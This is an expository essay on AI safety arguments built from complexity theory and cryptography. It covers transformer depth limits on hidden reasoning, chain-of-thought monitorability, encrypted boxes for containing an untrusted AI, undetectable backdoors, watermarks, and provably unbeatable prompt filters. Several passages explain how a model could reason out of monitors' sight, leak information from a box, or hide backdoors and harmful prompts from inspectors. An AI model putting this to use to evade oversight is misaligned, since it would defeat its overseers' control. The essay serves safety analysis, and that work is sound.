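Some researchers think a model's design sets a firmer limit on its reasoning than any capability test could establish. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and when it processes a token, it can use results from earlier tokens only in layers above the ones that computed them. To make a result available to the bottom layer, it has to write that result as a token. If a harmful plan takes more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model must therefore write part of the plan where people can read it.

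The safety margin here is the difference between the number of sequential steps the plan requires and the number a model can compute between two tokens. The number the plan requires is hard to estimate, partly because tasks that look sequential often have shortcuts.

### Tasks whose steps must be done in order

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text describes 1,024 shuffles of the cups. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow it through every shuffle in order. A model that can write would note the ball's position after each one. But someone who can do many things at once can find it faster by combining consecutive shuffles in pairs. That leaves 512 shuffles, then 256, and after ten rounds only one.

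Ten rounds should fit easily into 60 layers. If each layer could do one round, the model could follow 2^60 shuffles, far more than any text could describe.

Repeated squaring seems to have no such shortcut. If you start with 3 and repeatedly square the number and keep the remainder after dividing by 3,233, you get 3, 9, 81, 95, 2,559, 1,656, and so on. If the divisor is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to reach the millionth term without computing nearly all the earlier ones, unless they know the divisor's prime factors. With the factors, a few thousand multiplications are enough. Even this task is therefore sequential only under a hardness assumption of the same kind that RSA relies on.

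### What fixed depth rules out

Complexity theorists study these limits using circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from input to output. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a circuit of threshold gates, each of which takes a vote among any number of inputs, can reproduce a transformer that answers immediately. For a transformer with d layers, the circuit has depth

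3 + (9 + 2·d⊕)·d,

where d⊕ is the constant depth needed to add up a list of numbers. The length of the input does not appear in the formula, so the circuit is no deeper for a million tokens than for ten. The number of gates grows only polynomially. Circuits like this define a class of problems called TC0, and a transformer that writes nothing down can't solve any problem outside it. The proof assumes that the precision of the model's internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

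Written steps remove this ceiling. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) shows that a transformer that writes T steps can solve anything that a circuit with T gates can. In its experiments, writing steps greatly improved accuracy on shuffling and repeated squaring, especially for models with few layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) finds that a logarithmic number of steps (about ten for 1,024 shuffles) adds little, while a number proportional to the input length (about a thousand) adds considerably more.

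### A separation nobody has proved

These results limit transformers only if some problems of interest lie outside TC0. The cup problem is as hard as any in NC1, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Nearly all theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can follow the ball through arbitrarily many shuffles without writing. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) notes that any proof that a problem lies outside TC0 would immediately establish a limit on transformers.

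One limit depends on no unproved assumption. Li and colleagues showed that a transformer whose internal numbers have a fixed number of bits can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class. Theorists have known since the 1980s that AC0 circuits can't even tell whether a long list contains an odd or even number of ones.

The question about TC0 and NC1 still appears to be open in December 2026, although AI settled many other questions that year. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts, several of them on complexity theory, but the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that none brought a resolution of P versus NP any closer. He also wrote, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that the November proofs of VP ≠ VNP provide no technique for separating the traditional classes.

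Other evidence suggests that a proof could come suddenly. In late November, OpenAI proved a lower bound on the work needed to multiply matrices. Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected such a bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that slightly strengthening a kind of bound known since the 1990s would be enough to separate TC0 from NC1.

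A proof that the complexity classes differ would give the safety argument limited support, because it would be asymptotic. It would show that a 60-layer model fails at some number of shuffles, but not whether that number is a thousand or 2^60. A proof that the classes are the same might also have no practical effect, as might a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

Researchers disagree about what depth would be low enough to be reassuring. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a blog post from September 2026, cites Fabien Roger's criterion that a model still reasons mainly in text if no hidden chain exceeds 100,000 consecutive operations. By Roger's count, that is 250 times what GPT-3 does per token. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute put the question to specialists in circuit complexity, who so far agree that a limit on depth helps only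 if it is very low. The cup problem supports their view, since even 60 rounds allow an enormous amount of work when many operations can run at once.

### Minutes of human work without writing

Researchers can't derive from theory how many steps a dangerous plan takes, so they measure what models can do without writing. They usually report a time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models easy math problems and required them to answer immediately, without first writing out their reasoning as a chain of thought (CoT). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the best models' horizons had been doubling roughly every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, and Greenblatt thought its estimates were roughly reasonable.

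The 2026 paper *Think Fast* used a wider set of tasks and estimated 3 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with an interval from 50 seconds to about an hour. Its median forecast was that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, probably reached that level in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the *Think Fast* team, puts the model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely at 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on math alone. At the rate Greenblatt measured, a 3-minute horizon would have grown to only about 4.5 minutes in the five months since the *Think Fast* data ended.

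The estimate for Astra depends heavily on the assumption that it would fail tasks longer than those tested. The model scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the tests were too easy to show where it starts to fail. A direct fit to the short-answer tasks gave an estimate of two and a half hours. The team then added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks, assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, and got 19 minutes. One reader objected that Astra might well solve some tasks of that length. Leaving out the benchmarks on which scores didn't vary gave 9 minutes, still three times the GPT-5.5 figure.

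Human time is also a poor measure of consecutive steps. Astra answered every question requiring up to ten chained lookups, and 89 percent of a set of graduate-level science questions. Yet it solved only 31 percent of the sudoku puzzles and 15 percent of the KenKen puzzles (a related number game), many of which take a person less than a few minutes. People spend much of their time reading and remembering, which a model can do in parallel. A 30-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean Astra can silently carry out any plan that would take a person half an hour.

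### Fitting more reasoning between two tokens

Developers can shrink the margin by building deeper models. For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues estimate the number of consecutive operations between two tokens as

L · (4⌈log2 d⌉ + ⌈log2 S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the model, S the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens can do about 5,160 operations in a row. Doubling its width adds less than 5 percent, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. The table applies their formula to several variants of this invented model.

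| Design | Hidden operations in a row | Margin lost |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers | 5,160 | None |
| 120 layers | 10,320 | 1 bit |
| 60 layers, run 4 times per token | 20,640 | 2 bits |
| 60 layers, run 32 times per token | 165,120 | 5 bits |
| 60 layers, hidden state carried through 1,000 tokens | 5.2 million | 10 bits |

Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model above 17,000 operations, and extra layers make training slower and more expensive.

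A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes a token, which adds depth without adding parameters. News reports in September said that Astra works this way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, because those models may have been shallower than GPT-4.

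Even that could matter a good deal. *Think Fast* reports experiments on open-weight models suggesting that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the time horizon, though the researchers weren't very confident in the figure. If the same ratio held for loops, doubling or tripling the depth would raise a 3-minute horizon to between 19 and 55 minutes, enough to explain Astra's whole jump. But loops probably help less than new layers, and better training may account for much of Astra's gain. Raschka points out that a bigger model would also do more hidden computation and need fewer written steps.

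Greenblatt worries that OpenAI could raise the number of loops later with little or no retraining. Published experiments give some reason to doubt that this would be worthwhile. Although a research model with 3.5 billion parameters was trained with an average of 32 loops and could run with 64, the largest published looped model, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two. Nobody outside the companies knows whether many loops would be worthwhile in a frontier model.

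Models can also make better use of the depth they have, which counting layers doesn't measure. Developers can train a model to do several steps in a single pass that it previously had to write out. Extra text can also help, even if it contains no reasoning, because it gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. When the team that tested Astra added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt, Astra's score on competition math rose from 77 to 89 percent. Open-weight models have become only slightly deeper while time horizons have doubled every nine months, so better use of existing depth probably explains most of the growth in time horizons before Astra. That comparison is rough, because companies keep the depth of their closed models secret.

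Designs that carry hidden state from one token to the next would weaken these safety arguments the most. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a design where the top layer's output for each token becomes part of the input for the next, and the written token only adjusts that hidden state. A chain of reasoning can then continue through the whole text without being put into words, and its length grows with the number of tokens. The paper presents removing the depth limit as the main benefit and reports that the change adds no overhead when the model runs. A developer who wanted to keep reasoning readable would have to give up that benefit.

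Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that a model's hidden depth has no fixed limit if the model can store and later retrieve notes that people can't read, since each note could build on earlier ones. Notes in ordinary language don't remove the limit, even when many agents exchange them.

### Written reasoning that people can still read

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. They were optimistic partly because of the argument from depth, that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". They also observed that models often write out reasoning they could do silently. They considered the opportunity fragile because new architectures could make written reasoning unnecessary and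 further training could make it less readable. They recommended that developers consider these risks when deciding how to build and train models.

The argument from depth implies that a model must write something during a long computation, but not that people will understand what it writes. Chains of thought are readable mainly because models first learn to predict human text. Later training rewards right answers, and heavy use of it could gradually change what the words mean in the model's reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues count garbled reasoning as readable so that developers can calculate a model's depth before training it. A model could therefore keep the same depth while its written reasoning became useless to a human reader.

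Pachocki coauthored the 2025 paper. In September 2026, while defending Astra's limited depth, he wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture.

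## AI safety arguments built on cryptography and complexity theory

A transformer's fixed depth limits its hidden reasoning only if certain unproved conjectures about circuits are true. The hardness assumptions are explicit in other arguments, which researchers built from cryptographic tools or theorems from complexity theory. Some of these arguments are meant to guarantee safety even from a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Others imply that inspectors and filters must fail, so better attacks on cryptography would help the defenders.

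An argument of this kind is more durable if its assumption is less specific. The least specific assumption in common use is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers have many unrelated candidates, and an argument that needs only one can still hold if all the others fail. An argument that needs hard lattice problems has fewer alternatives. None of the main arguments requires elliptic curves, although software that implements the arguments might use them.

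### Running an untrusted AI under encryption

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data that it can't read. Gentry (2010) explains in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* that a worker without the decryption key can compute any function of the encrypted data. The result is encrypted too, so only the owner of the key can read it. Gentry published the first such system in 2009, and its security assumes that a certain lattice problem is hard.

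In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) proposed using this encryption to contain a dangerous AI. The example is a self-improving AI called Hal, which may be able to design a safe successor but might destroy the world if set free. The operator encrypts Hal's code and runs it on a machine kept apart from the secret key. Hal can study any data the operator supplies and write to an encrypted output channel. The operator then destroys Hal, tests under encryption whether the output is the code of a certifiably safe AI, and decrypts only the one-bit result. If the output passes, the operator runs the new AI under encryption and decrypts only that AI's output.

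Hal's execution should then have "no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world". If someone could feasibly compute from the machine's heat or radiation whether it was running Hal or a harmless program of the same length, they could tell two encrypted programs apart without the key, which the hardness assumption rules out. The argument therefore covers even physical signals that nobody has thought of, as long as they come from a machine without the key. Christiano concedes that a powerful AI might pick up traces of the key from the decrypting machine, and suggests more elaborate cryptography or a quantum computer to prevent this.

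If the lattice assumption failed, the proof would no longer apply, but Hal would not necessarily escape. Hal doesn't have the key, so somebody outside would probably have to decrypt what Hal had written. The greater danger may come from stored copies, because anyone who kept Hal's encrypted code or its rejected messages could read them years later, once a good enough attack appeared. An operator can reduce this risk by deleting everything after each run.

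In the discussion under the post, Christiano wrote that the friendliness test was weaker than the encryption, and that a proven quarantine would work "unless my computational assumptions are incorrect". One commenter thought it very unlikely that people would learn to verify a safe AI designed by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe AI themselves. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, but that formally defining "friendly" might be as hard as the original problem.

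The box is more plausible for narrower tasks. If a question has only one correct answer and a program can check it, Hal can either give that answer or fail. If a thousand answers would pass, Hal can send about ten bits of its own information by choosing among them. Speed is another obstacle, because homomorphic encryption makes computation far slower. At a 10,000-fold slowdown, an hour of Hal's computation would take about 14 months.

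The 2026 lattice results matter more for this proposal than for ordinary encrypted traffic. Modern homomorphic encryption relies on a lattice problem called learning with errors, which also underlies most of the post-quantum algorithms NIST selected, according to *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*. The faster systems use structured lattices, usually with one very large block, and Anthropic's quantum algorithm has its advantage on large blocks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group estimated the computing resources the algorithm needs only for the smallest versions of NIST's standards, so its reassuring estimate doesn't apply to homomorphic encryption. An operator could switch to unstructured lattices, for which Anthropic found no better attack, but Hal would then run even more slowly.

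A later paper, *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023), proposes to avoid the hardness assumption by using encryption that no amount of computing could break. But its schemes run only on quantum computers, and no existing quantum computer could run a large AI.

### What a proof can guarantee

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose relying mainly on mathematical proof to make AI safe. They argue that however intelligent an AI becomes, "it can't do what's provably impossible". Every powerful program would carry a proof that it meets a written specification, and chips would not run programs without one. A machine that makes DNA would likewise start only when given a proof of safety. AI systems would write the programs and find the proofs, while people would keep control of the specifications. Nobody would need to trust the AI that found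 a proof, because a simple and reliable program can check the proof.

This kind of guarantee doesn't weaken as computers get faster. If a program provably never writes outside its own part of the memory, that stays true however much computing power an attacker uses. But the plan also depends on other kinds of claims.

| Claim | Basis | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The program meets its specification | Proof | A mistake in the proof checker |
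| Only authorized people can change the rules | Unforgeable digital signatures | A better attack on the signature system |
| The chip behaves like its mathematical model | Physics and careful manufacturing | Tampering, or an effect missing from the model |
| The specification rules out serious harm | Human judgment | A harmful act nobody thought to forbid |

The hardness assumption is easy to overlook. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify formally that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. If a program provably meets that specification and an attacker then learns to compute valid credentials from public information, the attacker can get in even though the proof is still correct. Ruling this out would require a proof that credentials are hard to forge, and nobody has proved that for any signature system in common use.

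The plan doesn't need any particular kind of signature, since John Rompel showed in 1990 that signatures can be built from any one-way function. Existing systems are more exposed. Tegmark and Omohundro's "provable contracts" generalize blockchain smart contracts, and Bitcoin's signatures depend on elliptic curves. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the companies didn't say in their December statement whether the weaknesses affect elliptic curves.

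Tegmark and Omohundro compare the guarantees of their hardware to immutable laws of physics. Immutability is a drawback for cryptography, because a chip that permanently accepts one signature system can't replace it once it is broken. Their proposal does allow rules for changing the rules, but a chip would presumably rely on signatures to authenticate such a change. The owner would therefore have to replace the signature system before an attacker could forge a replacement order.

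Specifications are a harder problem. AI has become much better at finding proofs since 2023, but a person still has to check that a formal statement expresses what was intended, as Szeider did for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That statement was a precise claim about running times, but nobody has a comparably precise statement of what it means for an AI to do no harm.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible. A proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories, and a design simple enough to prove safe might need an impossible amount of computing power. The objection is strongest against a proof that an AI will never harm anyone, and much weaker against a proof that a chip runs only approved programs, because the latter depends on fairly well-understood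 physics.

### Watermarks that only a key can reveal

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that lets its developer recognize the text. Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir introduced undetectable watermarks for language models in 2023. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose each token. Their method replaces these with numbers that look random but come from a secret key. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and see that the text matches them more closely than chance would explain. Assuming only that one-way functions exist, no efficient program without the key can distinguish watermarked answers from the model's ordinary ones, even if it can choose the prompts.

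A model can hide a watermark in its text only if it has some freedom in its choice of words, as it does when writing an essay but not when naming the capital of France. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) explicitly assumes that every stretch of text of a certain length is unpredictable enough. Its method embeds a digital signature in the text, so anyone can check the mark with a public key, but only the developer can create it.

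Undetectability doesn't guarantee that a watermark survives editing. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines robustness separately. It means that no efficient attacker, even one who can request watermarked text and test for the mark, can produce a text that fails the test despite containing a long enough passage close to a watermarked one. The guarantee covers only text that meets the definition of "close". Someone who asks another model to rewrite an essay in new words may get text that doesn't meet it, without breaking any cryptography. Ball, Gluch and colleagues say in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that fully provable watermarking is still beyond the state of the art.

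Some newer methods need a more specific assumption. The undetectable scheme in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) relies on the difficulty of learning sparse parities with noise. The secret is a set of about log n positions in a string of n bits, and the function outputs whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, with some outputs wrong. For 1,024 bits and ten secret positions there are about 2^78 possible secrets, so the security margin can't be much larger than that, and any method faster than trying them all would make it smaller. The 2026 attack on structured lattices doesn't apply directly, because this is a problem about noisy codes.

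If the function behind an undetectable watermark were broken, outsiders could recognize marked text and strip the mark more easily. If a signature-based watermark were broken, anyone could forge a company's mark on text its model didn't generate. An attacker could also backdate the forgery, which would cast doubt on genuine marks from before the break. A developer could protect older evidence by recording its date with a trusted third party.

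Neither failure seems close for one-way functions in general, since developers still have many candidates after the AI-assisted attacks of 2026. An easier way to avoid watermarks is to run an open-weight model without one.

### Backdoors that an inspector can't find

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company could plant a backdoor that makes the model approve any application after a tiny change, such as a different last digit in the amount requested. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on ordinary applications, but those tests will almost never include the altered ones. Goldwasser and colleagues use this example to introduce their 2022 theorems, which differ in how much of the model the bank can see.

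A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that someone who can only query the original and backdoored versions cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. This theorem assumes secure digital signatures, which require only that one-way functions exist. It doesn't cover someone who examines the model's code or weights.

Their other theorems cover such a bank, but only for simpler models. One is about random Fourier features, a method that transforms the data with randomly chosen waves and then trains a basic classifier. The dishonest company follows the method but tampers with its random numbers. To detect this from the finished model and its training data, an inspector would have to solve lattice problems that researchers believe are hard. A similar theorem for small neural networks assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of points hidden in a random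 network that are all connected to each other.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider defenses that work without finding the backdoor. The bank could require proof that the company trained the model correctly and generated its random numbers honestly, though this adds a lot of computation and doesn't help if the bank is also paying for the company's expertise. It could train the model a little further, but they show that the signature-based backdoor can survive this. It could also add random noise to each application before the model reads it, which can work if the bank knows roughly how large the secret changes are.

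Backdoors planted only through corrupted training data are easier to defend against. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that a procedure for installing a trigger rule from labeled examples also learns the rule. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover a good approximation of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

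Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when recovering the secret meant solving a lattice-type problem. This result is unusually durable because it doesn't depend on any particular problem being hard. But the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, which may be difficult to get before anyone has used the backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write a secret directly into the weights.

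### Filters that are weaker than the model

Companies often run a small, fast model that screens requests before they reach the main model. Ball and colleagues prove that for some models, no filter of this kind works. Their main theorem shows that, given a source of varied, innocent prompts, there can be a second source, about as fast, whose prompts make a particular model produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from the innocent ones.

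The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which a person can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of sequential computation. The standard example is repeated squaring modulo the product of two large primes. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and find the instructions inside, while a filter that runs for less time can't detect the puzzle.

| What the defender can't detect | Which defender | Assumption |
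|---|---|---|
| A backdoor in any classifier | A tester who can only query the model | Secure signatures, so one-way functions |
| A backdoor in a random-features classifier | An efficient inspector with the weights and data | Hard lattice problems |
| A backdoor in a small neural network | An efficient inspector with the weights and data | Hard planted-clique problems |
| Harmful prompts | A filter much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
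| Harmful prompts from a user who shares a secret with the model | Any efficient filter | One-way functions |
| Harmful prompts made with the model's public key | Any efficient filter | Public-key encryption |
| Harmful answers | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |

An algorithm is "efficient" here if its running time grows only polynomially. Ball and colleagues also study filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. They show that if a watermark can survive certain edits, some harmful prompt can survive the same edits. Robust watermarks therefore partly conflict with reliable rewriting filters.

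These theorems show that bad models can exist, but not that any company has trained one. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their main theorem behave in a contrived way. In their result on harmful answers, they also construct the measure of harm, which the filter can't consult. They reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses turn into real attacks, and cite a seemingly contrived flaw in Ethereum contracts that cost more than $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason not to promise a perfect filter, but it doesn't show how often a typical filter will fail against ordinary criminals.

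The theorems also leave the defender some options. The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter with as much time as the model, which could solve the same puzzle, or to a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. A language model would probably have to write out a long chain of squarings or run a program to do them, and a monitor could notice either. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe and that a guard must be about as capable as the system it guards. They see little reason to use the untrusted system if the guard is that capable. Developers may still have a reason to use it if making a capable model trustworthy costs more than making a capable model.

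If the assumptions failed, defenders would still have to build a working detector. Someone who could factor large numbers could solve the standard time-lock puzzle quickly, but using a different puzzle would restore the theorem. A breakthrough in solving lattice problems could both help defenders, by exposing a hidden backdoor, and hurt them, by breaking the encryption around a contained AI. The 2026 algorithm is more likely to hurt them because it exploits structured lattices, which fast homomorphic encryption uses, while the lattice backdoor relies on the hardness of unstructured ones.

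### The claim that human-like AI is out of reach

Some researchers think complexity theory makes human-level AI impossible in practice. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, say they have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and call any AI built soon a "decoy" at best. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported this as a claim that machine learning will never have enough computing power to reach human-level AI. If that were true, people could stop worrying about some of the risks.

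The theorem concerns a learner that sees examples of situations and human behavior in them. The learner must find a program A, no longer than some limit, that does at least slightly better than guessing:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation of size n, B_s is the set of acceptable behaviors in s, and B is the set of all behaviors. The advantage ε(n) may be small, but it must be at least 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. The task looks easy because the learner needs to succeed only with some modest probability.

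Van Rooij and colleagues connect the learning problem to a known NP-hard problem. In that problem, either a short program predicts every answer in a collection of data, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the task is to decide which. A learner that could succeed on any data could also tell these cases apart. The argument therefore relies only on the widely held belief that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution, and not on assumptions about lattices, elliptic curves or one-way functions.

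Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The informal argument is about human behavior, but the formal proof allows data from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behavior is much more regular. For example, chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have a structure that learning programs can exploit. The proof shows that no learner can handle every possible source, which computer scientists already knew.

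Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing "human behavior" with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet programs have done it since 2012. The proof would show the same for the trivial task of learning whether a picture is darker or lighter than average gray.

To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behavior mathematically and show that it in particular is hard to learn from. They would also have to account for learning methods that happen to suit it, as certain neural networks suit photographs. Choosing only the hardest examples of human behavior wouldn't help much. Nobody can learn to predict messages a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but a machine can be human-like without that ability. Guerzhoy claims to show only that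 this proof doesn't rule out human-like AI, not that such AI is achievable.

The same weakness affects any safety argument based on worst-case hardness. A problem is hard in the worst case if every method is slow on at least some inputs, and the inputs that matter may not be among them. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet Tegmark and Omohundro note that by 2000 engineers routinely checked chip designs with programs that solve it. Cryptographers need more than worst-case hardness, because a cipher is useless if only a few of its keys are hard to find. Some lattice problems are valuable to them partly because researchers have proved that solving random cases would also solve the worst cases of a related problem. Van Rooij and colleagues have no such proof for human behavior.

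The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes little here, because NP-hard problems may still have no efficient solution. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many results based on the refuted hypothesis also survive almost intact. They return to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, that no algorithm solves every formula of length L in time

2^(L^(1−ε))

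for any fixed ε greater than zero. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. One result based on the old hypothesis concerned finding a route that visits every point of a flat network exactly once. It ruled out any method whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, where n is the number of points. The new version rules out exponents of n^(1/2−ε), which is nearly as strong. Researchers could have relied on the older assumption all along and given up very little. But this, too, is a hypothesis about the worst case.

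Even a correct proof that human-like AI is computationally infeasible would offer limited reassurance. A "decoy" that doesn't reproduce human cognition could still do serious harm, such as by finding software flaws or helping to design a weapon.

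## How to set a threshold that allows for decay

Cryptographers expect their security margins to shrink, so careful ones recommend a key length together with the year until which it should hold. They start from what attackers can do today and add enough bits to cover the years until then. A government could set a threshold for AI training compute in much the same way, although its starting figures would be less reliable and caution would have greater drawbacks.

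### Key lengths with an expiry date

In January 1996, seven specialists, including Diffie, Rivest and Wiener, recommended minimum key lengths for ordinary secret-key ciphers in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996). They started from the cost of an attack, estimating that a $10 million machine built from custom chips could find a 56-bit DES key in six minutes and a $300 million machine could find one in 12 seconds. A 75-bit key would take the first machine about six years and the second about 70 days. Finding each 75-bit key would cost the attacker about $19 million, which the specialists thought was enough protection for the data of 1996.

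Blaze and colleagues wanted data encrypted at the time to stay safe for 20 years, because equipment stays in use for years and some secrets have to last even longer. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, attackers will be able to search for keys about 14 bits longer by the end of that period. Adding 14 to the 75 bits needed at the time gives 89, and they recommended 90. The calculation assumes that attackers will find no method faster than trying every key. Blaze and colleagues admit that cryptographers regard this assumption as rash and that many would make keys at least twice as long.

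Lenstra and Verheul turned this reasoning into a model that anyone can rerun with other assumptions. The user chooses the last year in which DES still seemed adequate (s), the number of months in which computing power per dollar doubles (m) and the number of years in which attackers' budgets double (b). For a cipher about as fast as DES, a key that must hold until year y needs

56 + (y − s) · (12/m + 1/b) bits.

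The defaults are 1982, 18 months and 10 years. For 2026 this gives 56 + 44 × 0.767, or 90 bits after rounding up. RSA needs an extra term because attacks on it also improve, and the model gives a minimum of about 2,240 bits for 2026. By the same model, the widely used 2,048-bit keys are adequate only until 2022.

The 1996 group expected 90 bits to last until 2016, ten years less than the other forecast. The two forecasts assume almost the same rate of progress, 0.70 and 0.77 bits a year. They differ mainly in where they start, since the 1996 group's forecast requires 75 bits in 1996 and the other requires only 67.

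The steady part of the model has mostly erred on the side of caution. Lenstra and Verheul checked their hardware rate against two DES machines. It predicted that a $1 million machine would take about six hours per key in 1993, but Wiener's design took 3.5. For 1998 it predicted a machine about 24 times faster than the one the EFF built, a gap they attributed to the small scale of the EFF's project. Factoring records have since advanced at about half the rate they allowed for, and the price of AI computing has fallen more slowly than their 18-month doubling implies.

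A 90-bit key would still not stop the largest attackers. In 2025 the world's Bitcoin miners passed 10^21 hash computations a second, and machines that tried keys at that speed would find a 90-bit key in about a week. But the model's standard is only the level of security that DES gave a business in 1982, when a $50 million machine could have found a key in about two days.

The model did worse on developments it left out. Lenstra and Verheul did not account for quantum computers, and they assumed that cryptanalysis would keep advancing at roughly its pace since 1970. Governments are now replacing RSA mainly because of quantum computers, and AI-assisted cryptanalysis has given them another reason to hurry.

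### Preparing for replacement

A longer key is little help against a jump like the one that broke SIKE, so cryptographers also build systems in which people can quickly replace a broken algorithm. They call this crypto-agility. It starts with knowing where the algorithms are. The NSA's December 2026 guidance told operators to inventory their public-key algorithms and decide what to do about equipment they can't update.

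The dates for replacing older public-key systems are now much earlier. Otto reports that an executive order in 2026 moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. Google's target is 2029, while Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones sooner. A technology company can replace its software faster than a government with decades of old equipment.

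After Anthropic's quantum algorithm appeared, the Cryptography Incident Review Group advised people to keep adopting the new lattice standards, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break the older systems. It told users to choose the highest security level that each application can support, to build systems they can change quickly, and to consider hybrids, which protect the same data with two systems so that an attacker has to break both.

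Suppose each of two systems has a 2 percent chance a year of a sudden break. Over ten years, each has an 18 percent chance of failing, but the chance that both fail is only about 3 percent if their failures are independent. The failures of two lattice systems would probably not be independent, so the group recommends combining systems with different mathematical foundations. It also wants NIST to standardize a more diverse set of systems, even if some are less efficient.

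### A threshold for training compute

The same approach gives a simple rule for AI. Let D be the training compute at which a dangerous capability appears with today's methods, g the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, T the number of years until the next review, and J an allowance for a sudden improvement. To catch a model with that capability throughout the period, the threshold has to be no higher than

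X = D / (g^T · J).

If D is 10^26 FLOP, the yearly gain is sixfold, the review comes after two years and the allowance for a jump (J) is tenfold, then X is 10^26 / (6² × 10), or about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The table keeps D and J the same and varies the yearly gain and the time until review.

| Years until review | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
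| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^21 | 1.0 × 10^21 |

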